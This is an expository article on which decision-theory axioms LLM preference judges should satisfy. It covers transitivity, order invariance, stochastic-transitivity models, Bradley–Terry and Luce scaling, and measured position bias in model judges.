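# Which Rationality Axioms Should an Ideal Preference Judge Satisfy?

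## What a preference judge does and what an axiom asks of it

A preference judge is a person or model that reads candidate answers to a request and either picks the better one or rates each one. Researchers and companies now give much of this work to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, because most requests to chatbots have no answer key. They use the verdicts to rank models, train new ones and choose which of several drafts a user sees.

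Decision theory, the study of rational choice, provides tests for such a judge in its axioms, which are consistency conditions on preferences. For example, preferences should not run in a circle, and adding a third option should not change how the other two compare. Economists and philosophers wrote these axioms for people choosing among goods or gambles. Whether a good judge of answers should satisfy them depends largely on what the judge is for and why it breaks an axiom when it does.

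### Formats and uses

Formally, a preference judge is a function that takes a request and a menu of answers, listed in some order, and returns a score, a choice or a ranking. In pointwise judging, the menu has one answer and the judge returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the menu has two answers and the judge picks the better one or, in some setups, declares a tie. In listwise judging, the judge sees several answers at once and ranks them. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes how the first two formats can also produce a ranking, either by sorting the scores or by running a vote or tournament over all the pairwise choices. But the formats can give different results. A judge may give one answer a 7 and another a 6, then pick the second when it sees both together. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines this as score-comparison inconsistency.

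When the judge is a language model, it computes a probability for each possible verdict, then outputs either the most likely verdict or one drawn at random from that distribution. A preference that looks all-or-nothing may therefore have a probability of only 55%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the distribution's average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

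Pointwise scores are coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct values, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking for a direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. A pointwise judge also cannot detect that two answers repeat each other, a limit that *RLPO* (2026) points out for ranked lists of reviews. Pairwise judging avoids most ties but needs more calls to the model, because $n$ answers make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), ranking 15 items took 105 pairwise calls or one listwise call, and the single call came slightly closer to the reference ranking (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85). The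 format also affects how judges compare with each other. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked the same judges both pairwise and pointwise and got similar but not identical orders. Its explanation is that pairwise tests measure how well a judge tells two candidates apart, while pointwise tests measure whether a score is meaningful on its own.

Leaderboards are the most visible use. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the average of the verdicts becomes the model's score. Developers also turn verdicts into training signals. In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe, the judge checks an answer $o$ to a request $x$ against a list of criteria, each with a weight $w_k$, and the answer earns the reward

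$$r(x,o)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[\text{criterion } k \text{ met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)},$$

which is the weight of the criteria it meets as a share of the total positive weight. A reward model does the same job without the checklist: it is a scorer that has learned from human preference labels what to reward. The remaining use is best-of-$n$ selection, where a system drafts several answers and the judge picks one to send.

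These uses put different demands on a judge. An average over hundreds of prompts can be accurate despite many wrong verdicts, but selection depends on the order within one small menu. Landesberg gives the example of four drafts with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that scores all four equally has to pick at random, for an expected quality of about 0.74. Its scores may still correlate well with true quality across prompts if it can tell easy prompts from hard ones. In his main test, the judge's scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, yet its picks achieved only 21% of the gain over chance that perfect selection would have brought.

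### Four axioms and three answers about bread

Suppose a user asks why their bread comes out dense. Answer A is brief, with two sentences on the most likely cause, too short a rise. Answer B is thorough and goes through six causes with a fix for each. Answer C is tailored to the user, asking what flour and yeast they have and giving advice for each likely reply.

*Order invariance* means that the verdict does not depend on the order in which the judge reads the answers. A judge breaks it by choosing A when A comes first and B when B comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip, and found that four judges agreed with a benchmark's reference verdict on only 47–51% of the pairs where they flipped, compared with 60–69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

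*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A judge violates it if it prefers A to B because A gets to the point, B to C because B covers more, and C to A because C suits the user. These verdicts form a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce them, since A would have to score higher than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example with the same structure, using three boxes of Christmas ornaments in which a different coloured ball decides each comparison. The axiom also covers ties, so a judge that ties A with B and B with C should not prefer A to C.

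*Completeness* means that for any two answers, the judge either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The judge would violate this axiom if it could not weigh thoroughness against fit when comparing B and C, and so neither preferred one nor considered them equal. Such violations rarely show in practice because most prompts for model judges allow only a winner or a tie.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means, roughly, that C should not affect how A compares with B. The name covers several distinct conditions, and the easiest to picture is about choosing from a menu. If the judge picks A from all three answers, it should still pick A when C is removed. People can have good reasons to violate this condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest takes an apple when the basket also holds an orange, but takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit.

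Any pointwise judge that always gives the same answer the same score satisfies all four axioms, because scores can always be ranked and each answer is scored without reference to the others. Even a judge that scored answers by word count would pass. Satisfying the axioms is therefore not evidence of good judgment, and it is harder to say what a violation is evidence of.

### Noise, bias or value

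A judge may breach an axiom because of noise, meaning random variation from one run to the next. Model judges are noisier than many users suppose. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with the answers, instructions and model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Between one run and the next, 21.2% of the outcomes changed. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcomes changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most of the changes were in close calls. Where an earlier run had found no margin, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with roughly 5% at the widest margins. Noise also varies widely between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four leading models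 at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and about 40% on close calls.

Bias is a systematic lean towards something that has no bearing on quality, and more runs do not remove it. Comparing a changed input with a plain repeat distinguishes bias from noise. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) did this on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Repeating the run with the questions reshuffled changed 0.52% of 1.19 million answers overall, and at most 4.2% for the noisiest model. Swapping the order of the options changed 38–73% of answers in the same group of models, far more than noise can explain. Without the repeat, a flip rate can mislead. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three closed models and found that for two of them, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking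 the same question again.

Noise and bias also need different remedies, because averaging many runs reduces noise but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that most of the essay-scoring models it tested were reliable on a single pass but that each erred in its own direction, so repeated runs only made a biased estimate more precise.

A violation of an axiom may also be a stable pattern that expresses a value. The dinner guest would decline the last apple every time out of good manners. Rerunning the comparison cannot distinguish such a pattern from bias, since both persist. Telling them apart requires judging, for the task at hand, whether the factor that changed the verdict is a reason for it. An answer's position on the screen is no reason to think it better, but the purpose of the comparison can be. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7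 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. New criteria are meant to cause some change of this kind.

Noise can make even a transitive judge produce cycles. Suppose a judge ranks the bread answers A, B, C, and reports each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the A–C verdict is wrong, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$, or if only the A–C verdict is right, which has probability $p(1-p)^2$. The total probability of a cycle is therefore $p(1-p)$. With one verdict in five wrong, this judge produces a cycle in 16% of triples, compared with 25% for a judge that tosses coins. One inconsistent triple is therefore hardly evidence that a judge's underlying ranking is intransitive, especially when the answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that verdicts on close pairs are near coin flips, and that human annotators also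 disagree most on these pairs.

So a test of transitivity has to use rates, and it needs an account of why the verdicts vary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) compares two accounts. In the first, the judge has one fixed ranking and makes errors, and the test is whether some ranking agrees with its verdicts at least half the time on every pair. In the second, the judge has a mixture of transitive rankings and draws one afresh for each verdict. Suppose it draws A-B-C two times in five, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A one time in five each. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. These rates form a cycle although no single ranking does, so the judge fails the fixed-ranking test and passes the mixture test. A judge can also fail only the mixture test. If A always beats B and B always beats C, every ranking in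 the mixture must place A above C, so a judge that chooses A over C only half the time fails. It still passes the fixed-ranking test, because the ranking A-B-C agrees with its verdicts at least half the time on every pair.

Pooling the data to get around this problem can hide failures. Wasson and colleagues tested five language models, and none passed either test on all of its separate sets of choices. When they averaged each model's choices over different scenarios and both orders of presentation, four of the five passed both tests.

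### Describing, prescribing and modelling

An axiom can serve as a description, a norm or a modelling assumption, and evidence against it in one role may not count against it in the others. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky illustrate this with transitivity in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*. Transitivity is only roughly true as a description of people, whose preferences occasionally cycle because their tastes shift or they attend to different attributes in different comparisons. That alone does not refute it as a norm. A norm has to be judged by argument, and perhaps by what people think once someone has shown them the conflict between the norm and their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) recounts a 1968 study in which business executives violated many of the standard axioms. On reflection, they tended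 to correct their violations of transitivity, but some of their other violations were much more persistent.

As a modelling assumption, an axiom is a condition that a method needs in order to work. For a finite set of answers, a single list of scores can reproduce every verdict if and only if the verdicts are complete and transitive. Anyone who publishes a leaderboard with one number per model, usually from the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the judge's verdicts meet these conditions, even if they do not. The assumption can be useful even if it is not exactly true. Bell and colleagues describe economists as using idealised rational agents in this way, as a first approximation to real ones.

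A task can require completeness even if the axiom is neither an accurate description of people nor a norm of rationality. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who helped to found the theory, thought completeness very dubious as an idealisation of reality, and many philosophers also reject it as a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without violating the other axioms, especially transitivity. A full ranking by score requires completeness, but best-of-$n$ selection does not, because a judge that ranks A above everything else on the menu does not have to compare B and C.

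The judge's purpose matters just as much. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives the approximation of human preferences as a key objective of model judges, and judges are usually tested on that. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored their judges against human votes. For accuracy they kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the voters were unanimous. For a second measure they averaged the votes, so the best possible verdict on a split panel was the split itself. Now suppose the five draws in the bread example are five readers. Two rank the answers A-B-C, and the other three rank them B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. Three of the five prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A, so a judge that predicts the majority correctly on every pair must produce a cycle. Similarly, if readers tend to favour whichever answer they see first, an accurate forecast of their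 choices has to favour it too. Neither argument applies to a judge whose task is to say which answer contains fewer factual mistakes, because "fewer than" is transitive and the number of mistakes in A does not depend on where A appears or which other answers are offered.

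## How comparisons become scores

A pairwise judge returns verdicts such as "A is better than B", but a leaderboard or a training reward needs numbers. Measurement theory is the study of when such comparisons justify numbers and what the numbers then mean. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, name two basic problems. The existence problem is whether any assignment of numbers reproduces the comparisons, and the uniqueness problem is how many other assignments would also reproduce them. If very different numbers fit the same verdicts, only the properties those numbers share are information about the judge.

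### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The degree of uniqueness determines the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order of the numbers has meaning, and any change that preserves the order gives an equally good scale. On an interval scale, the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, but comparisons of differences have meaning. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, only the unit is arbitrary, so ratios also have meaning. A woman twice her brother's age in years is also twice his age in months.

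The type of scale matters when you average scores. Suppose a judge gives one model's two answers 1 and 9, and another model's answers 4 and 5. The first model wins on average, by 5 to 4.5. If the scores are only ordinal, their square roots are equally valid because they keep the same order, and with those the second model wins, by about 2.1 to 2. When a judge scores from 1 to 10, the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

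Length has a ratio scale because two equal rods laid end to end make one that is twice as long. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that psychologists had no such operation and so could not measure anything. Likewise, two decent answers about bread do not combine into one that is twice as good. Luce and Suppes describe how later theorists found other ways to measure. For example, a judge might be able to say whether A improves on B by more than B improves on C. If these comparisons meet certain consistency conditions, they produce an interval scale.

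If a judge's plain verdicts on a finite set of answers are complete and transitive, a utility function $u$ can assign the answers scores that represent only their order, with $u(x)\ge u(y)$ exactly when the judge considers $x$ at least as good as $y$. One such function scores each answer by counting the answers in the set, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then by transitivity $x$ is also at least as good as everything that $y$ matches or beats, so its score is at least as high. If $x$ is strictly better, its count also includes $x$ itself, which $y$'s does not, so its score is higher. Completeness ensures that these two cases cover every pair.

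This utility function is only ordinal. A judge that ranks the bread answers A, B, C gives them scores of 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 2 and 1 would fit its verdicts equally well. The verdicts don't show whether A is slightly or vastly better than B.

### What win rates add

Repeated verdicts carry more information than single ones. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C only 55% of the time, a natural scale places A further from B than B is from C. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who tried to measure sensation by counting the smallest steps a person would notice at some fixed rate.

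Write $P(A,B)$ for the rate at which A beats B, whether across repeated runs of one judge or across many judges. Transitivity then comes in three strengths. If $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$ are both at least one half, the conditions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{weak:}\quad & P(A,C)\ge \tfrac12\\
\text{moderate:}\quad & P(A,C)\ge \min\{P(A,B),\,P(B,C)\}\\
\text{strong:}\quad & P(A,C)\ge \max\{P(A,B),\,P(B,C)\}
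\end{aligned}
$$

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses slightly stricter versions of moderate and strong transitivity that rule out some exact ties. It also counts how many orders of the win rates each condition allows. With three answers and three different win rates, weak transitivity allows all six possible orders, moderate allows four and strong allows two. With five answers, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows.

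Strong transitivity is demanding because some pairs are harder to compare than others. He and Natenzon recount the statistician L. J. Savage's example of a child who cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. A second bicycle, identical except for a bell, is clearly better than the first, but the child still cannot easily choose between the second bicycle and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony as reliably as over the plain bicycle. Similarly, a copy of answer A with a typo corrected should beat the original almost every time, but the corrected copy is no easier to compare with C.

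The same thing happens when there is a correct answer. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, people had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. People chose it 85% of the time over the one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other. They split evenly between the two smaller rectangles. These rates violate strong transitivity, although area itself is transitive. A violation can therefore be a sign that some comparisons are difficult, and doesn't prove that the quality being compared has no order.

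Without strong transitivity, win rates can be much harder to estimate from noisy comparisons. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that under strong transitivity, the error in estimating a full table of win rates for $n$ items shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If only moderate or weak transitivity holds, meaningful estimation is impossible in the worst case.

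### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

To turn win rates into scores, a model has to say how a difference in score affects the chance of winning. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one in 1927. Each time a judge considers an answer, it forms an impression equal to a fixed score plus a random error, and it picks the answer that makes the better impression. In the simplest version, the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution for every answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic curve:

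$$P(A,B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}=\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B},\qquad v=e^{u}.$$

In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) note that the Bradley-Terry model has the same structure as Thurstone's model, but with errors from a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are $v_A/v_B$, so odds multiply along a chain. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the odds that A beats C should be

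$$\frac{7}{3}\times 4=\frac{28}{3},$$

which is a win rate of 28/31, or about 90%. Thurstone's model gives about 91%.

Now suppose A beats C only 60% of the time. This satisfies weak transitivity, because A still wins more often than not. It violates moderate transitivity, which requires at least 70%, and strong transitivity, which requires at least 80%. It is also 30 percentage points below the Bradley–Terry prediction. A rate of 85% would satisfy strong transitivity but still be below that prediction.

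Software will fit a Bradley–Terry model to these rates anyway. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit has A beating B 57% of the time, B beating C 67% and A beating C 73%. The order A, B, C is right, but each fitted rate is off by 13 points. If nobody had compared A with C, the model would have fitted the other two rates perfectly and predicted that A beats C 90% of the time.

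He and Natenzon collect results that match each condition with the model it justifies. In the table below, $F$ is increasing in its argument, except in the row for strong transitivity, where it is increasing in the first score and decreasing in the second. The last three rows assume that no answer wins every time.

| Condition on win rates | Equivalent formula for $P(A,B)$ | What the scores mean |
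|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | $F\big((u_A-u_B)/s_{AB}\big)$, where $s_{AB}$ is the difficulty of the pair | Order only |
| Moderate transitivity | The same, but with difficulties that behave like distances | Order only |
| Strong transitivity | $F(u_A,u_B)$ | Order only |
| Acyclicity, a consistency condition on chains of win rates | $F(u_A-u_B)$ | Order and some comparisons of gaps |
| Product rule | Bradley–Terry | Ratio scale for $v$ |

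Even strong transitivity justifies only an ordinal scale, because a change in $F$ can offset any stretching of the scores. Gaps between scores become meaningful when the win rate depends only on the score difference. This imposes conditions across pairs. For example, if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. With many closely spaced answers, such conditions can determine the scores on an interval scale.

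The product rule requires a cycle of verdicts to be equally likely in both directions:

$$P(A,B)\,P(B,C)\,P(C,A)=P(A,C)\,P(C,B)\,P(B,A).$$

In the example with 60%, the left side is 0.224 and the right side is 0.036, so the rule fails badly. When the rule holds, the weights $v$ are unique except for their unit. Every weight can be doubled without changing any win rate, but squaring the weights would change the win rates.

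A ratio scale of this kind measures how reliably the judge prefers one answer to another, not how much better the answer is. The copy of A with a corrected typo might beat the original 99 times in 100 and so get 99 times its weight, even though the improvement is trivial. Also, if two judges had identical views of quality, the one that made more random errors would place the answers closer together.

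### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the approach from pairs to whole menus. His choice axiom says that the chance of choosing an answer $a$ from a menu $M$ is the chance that the choice falls within some smaller group $S$ containing $a$, multiplied by the chance of choosing $a$ when only $S$ is available:

$$P(a\mid M)=P(S\mid M)\,P(a\mid S).$$

As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, explain, this is equivalent to the constant-ratio rule, under which the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Luce proved that if every answer has some chance of winning each pairwise comparison, the axiom holds exactly when each answer has a positive weight $v$ and

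$$P(a\mid M)=\frac{v_a}{\sum_{b\in M}v_b}.$$

With two answers on the menu, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The 70% and 80% rates give A, B and C weights of 28/3, 4 and 1, so when all three are on the menu, a judge that obeys the axiom picks A 65% of the time, B 28% and C 7%. This is a strong prediction to make from pairwise data alone, and it tends to fail when the menu contains clones.

Luce called his axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the phrase a precise sense without assuming that every answer has some chance of being chosen. In their version, a judge satisfies the axiom if and only if it behaves as though it first narrowed the menu to the best answers under some complete and transitive ranking, and then picked among those at random in proportion to fixed weights. The ranking expresses the judge's view of quality, and the weights only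 break ties. Because the weights may reflect habits or associations unrelated to quality, a ratio scale could measure a bias very precisely.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Economists and psychologists use the term "random utility model" in a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense is the independent-noise model, in which each answer has one fixed score and verdicts vary only because of independent random errors. Thurstone's simplest version and the Bradley–Terry model are examples. The broad sense covers any mixture of rankings, whether within one judge or across a population. It includes every independent-noise model, because each set of errors puts the answers in some order, but it also includes mixtures that no independent-noise model can produce.

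Only the independent-noise model implies strong stochastic transitivity, and it does so only if the errors have the same distribution for every answer. Makhijani and Ugander show why with a set of four dice devised by the statistician Bradley Efron:

- Die A has four 4s and two 0s.
- Die B has six 3s.
- Die C has two 6s and four 2s.
- Die D has three 5s and three 1s.

The dice rolls are independent, yet A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The dice differ in both the average and the spread of their rolls. A judge's preferences could cycle in the same way if its impressions of some answers varied much more than its impressions of others. From here on, "independent-noise model" means one in which all errors have the same distribution.

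A mixture of rankings can fail even weak transitivity, as the mixture with the 60% cycle did. A mixture can also produce the 70%, 80% and 60% rates. Suppose that half of a group of readers rank the bread answers A-B-C, 10% rank them B-A-C, 20% B-C-A and 20% C-A-B. A beats B among the first and last groups, for 70%. B beats C among everyone except the last group, for 80%, and A beats C among the first two groups, for 60%. Every reader is consistent, and none of them finds any comparison hard.

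Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. These rates can be explained exactly if each person has a fixed ranking, with 39% putting fruit snacks first and most of the rest ranking KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third. A researcher who assumed that everyone had the same tastes would instead conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. In this experiment and another on how similar images look, Si found that differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity well, without any variation in how hard the options were to compare.

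Mixtures still have limits. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, so

$$P(A,C)\ge P(A,B)+P(B,C)-1.$$

If A beats B and B beats C at rates of 70% and 80%, A must beat C at least 50% of the time, so 60% is allowed. If both rates were 90%, the minimum would be 80%. Si shows that an observed 60% in that second case cannot come from differences in taste alone, even if each person's choices are also noisy, as long as those choices follow score differences. A single judge that found A and C unusually hard to compare could produce that 60%. The choice of model affects what a low win rate means, and pooled verdicts often fit both explanations. Asking each reader the same question several times would help separate the two, because readers with fixed tastes would repeat their answers.

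### Testing a model without an answer key

According to the theorem about utility functions, a list of scores fits the verdicts if and only if the verdicts are complete and transitive. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this form to evaluate AI models. A model with a coherent objective will satisfy the axioms. Conversely, if a model's responses satisfy the axioms, some objective fits them all, so no further test of the same responses could show that they are irrational in the sense the axioms define. Testing the axioms requires no labels, because a tester can invent the choice problems and check the responses against each other.

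His simplest case uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A model states probabilities $p_i$ for several events $E_i$, and an opponent may bet for or against each event at the odds those probabilities imply. The theorem says that the probabilities are coherent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees the opponent a profit. The size of the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is then a graded penalty:

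$$L(p)=\max_{b}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\big(\mathbb{I}[E_i\text{ occurs in }\omega]-p_i\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i|b_i|\le 1.$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$, negative for a bet against it, and $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose a judge has to say which of two answers contains fewer factual errors, and a tie is impossible. It gives A a 70% chance when A is shown first and B a 50% chance when B is shown first, for a total of 120%. An opponent who stakes half a unit against each answer gains 0.1 whichever is better, so $L(p)=0.1$. Andrews counts such inconsistencies between different wordings of one problem as genuine violations, but advises testing a model within a single role, since its probabilities need not be consistent across two forecaster roles.

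For preferences, he uses a theorem about shopping by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys four apples at $2 each and two pears at $1 each. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. The first purchase therefore suggests that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Afriat's theorem is that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that is continuous, rises with quantity and has diminishing returns.

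The matching penalty comes from the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the budgets used in the comparisons must shrink before the contradiction disappears. In the shopping example, this happens once the budgets fall below $8, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. The index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket costs exactly the available budget. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from continuous distributions avoids this problem with probability one, provided the shopper spends the whole budget. Money-pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from someone who chooses inconsistently, also avoid it but can jump when the choices change only slightly.

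A high index is impressive only if the test was hard to pass. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budget choices in four areas, better than people in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so there were fewer chances for contradictions than in a richer test.

Pairwise verdicts on answers allow a similar graded test. The penalty could be the smallest share of verdicts we would have to reverse to make them all fit a single ranking. For the cycle among the three bread answers, that share is one in three. Unlike Andrews's penalties, this one is hard to compute exactly for large sets of answers.

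Andrews suggests using his penalties in training as well as in evaluation, but he warns that coherence is not enough. A model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible objective. The judge that scores answers by word count, for instance, is already consistent, so training for consistency could not improve it. The choice of axioms also needs a defence. Standard expected utility theory rules out a preference for known risks over unknown ones, but Andrews notes that some people might want that preference in a system that faces real uncertainty.

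## Should the order of the answers matter?

A judge has to read the answers in some order, and whoever sets up the comparison usually picks that order at random or without thinking about it. Order invariance means that this choice makes no difference. For a pair, let $p_1$ be the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first, and $p_2$ the probability that it picks A when B comes first. The judge is order-invariant if $p_1=p_2$. For a longer menu $M$, the condition is

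$$P(a\mid M,\sigma)=P(a\mid M,\tau)$$

for every answer $a$ and any two orders $\sigma$ and $\tau$ of the list. If the judge returns a ranking, each possible ranking must have the same probability in every order.

Order invariance is a condition on probabilities, so one changed verdict does not violate it. A judge that picks A 55% of the time in either order is invariant, but if it judges the pair once in each order, it will pick different winners about half the time. Testing invariance on lists is also laborious, because even five answers can appear in 120 orders.

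### The swap test

The usual test for pairs is to run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the judge names different winners. In each reversal, the judge picked the same slot both times, either the first or the second. Noise alone would split the reversals about evenly between the two slots.

To put the lean on the same scale as the scores, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order term $b$ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

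$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=\begin{cases}u_A-u_B+b & \text{if A comes first}\\ u_A-u_B-b & \text{if B comes first.}\end{cases}$$

A positive $b$ means an answer is more likely to win from the first slot. Suppose A wins 80% of the time from the first slot and 35% from the second. The log-odds are about 1.4 and −0.6. Half their sum gives a score gap of 0.4, and half their difference gives $b=1$. Without this position bias, A would win about 60% of the time.

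*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) proves that showing the answers in only one order cannot separate a judge's preference from the effect of position. If A always comes first and wins 80% of the time, the judge may clearly prefer A, or it may have no preference and lean towards the first slot.

A very high reversal rate is informative by itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, consider a judge that prefers one answer and picks it with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order. It reverses with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% if $p$ is 0.9, 42% if $p$ is 0.7, and 50% at most, when $p$ is 0.5. Mixing easy and hard pairs cannot raise the average above 50%, since no single pair exceeds it. If order does affect the judge, the reversal rate for a pair is

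$$R=p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2=\tfrac12-2\left(p_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the judge picks a given answer when it is shown first and second. The probability that the judge's choice reverses when the answers are swapped exceeds one half only if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are on opposite sides of one half, so that the order changes which answer the judge is more likely to pick. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot 90% of the time reverses on 82% of pairs.

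A judge that reverses its choice less than 50% of the time when the answers are swapped can still be biased by their order. If A wins 95% of the time from the first slot and 60% from the second, the judge reverses 41% of the time. An unbiased judge that picks its favourite 71% of the time in either order has the same reversal rate. The direction of the reversals distinguishes the two judges. The biased judge picks the first slot both times in 93% of its reversals, while the unbiased judge does so in half of its reversals.

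### Order effects in people

People also respond to order. Ohio rotates the names on its ballots from precinct to precinct, which makes its elections a natural experiment. The political scientists Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 of the state's 1992 races and found an order effect in 48% of them, nearly always in favour of the name at the top. The average advantage was 2.5 percentage points, and it was larger where voters had less information, as in races without party labels. Survey researchers often find a similar advantage for early options when people read a list, and for late ones when they hear it.

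The order of questions can have much larger effects. In 1948, the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters. About 36% said yes when this question came first, compared with about 73% when it followed a question on whether Communist countries should admit American reporters.

In judged contests, later performers tend to do better. The psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin found this in decades of results from the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating, both when juries scored everyone at the end and when they scored each performance immediately. Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues removed differences in quality by asking people to choose a favourite from two to five samples that were secretly the same wine. Tasters favoured the first sample, and in longer sequences those who knew more about wine also favoured the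 last.

Vote counts provide a rough check on whether order affects people comparing AI answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. In the records that Cai and colleagues used, people chose answer "a" 2,771 times and answer "b" 2,659 times (51% to 49%). If the site assigned models to the two slots at random, the average lean toward either slot is unlikely to exceed two or three percentage points. But these voters never saw the same pair in both orders, and voters who lean in opposite directions would cancel out in the total.

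### Order effects in models

The order of the answers strongly affected early model judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used the swap test to measure how often judges kept their verdict and which position they favoured when they changed it. In the same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed that, with ChatGPT as the judge, they could make the weaker model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order of the answers.

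Measurements from 2026 range from almost no effect of order to near-total dependence on it. Awuni and colleagues had four open-weight models from 2024 judge each other's answers, and those of smaller versions, to 194 chat prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The preferred answer changed in 55.4% of 4,656 swapped pairs, which is more than independent noise can explain. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. A judge that ignored the answers' content and picked the first one 88% of the time would match Gemma's rate. The rates for Llama and Qwen could come from noise, a weaker position bias or both.

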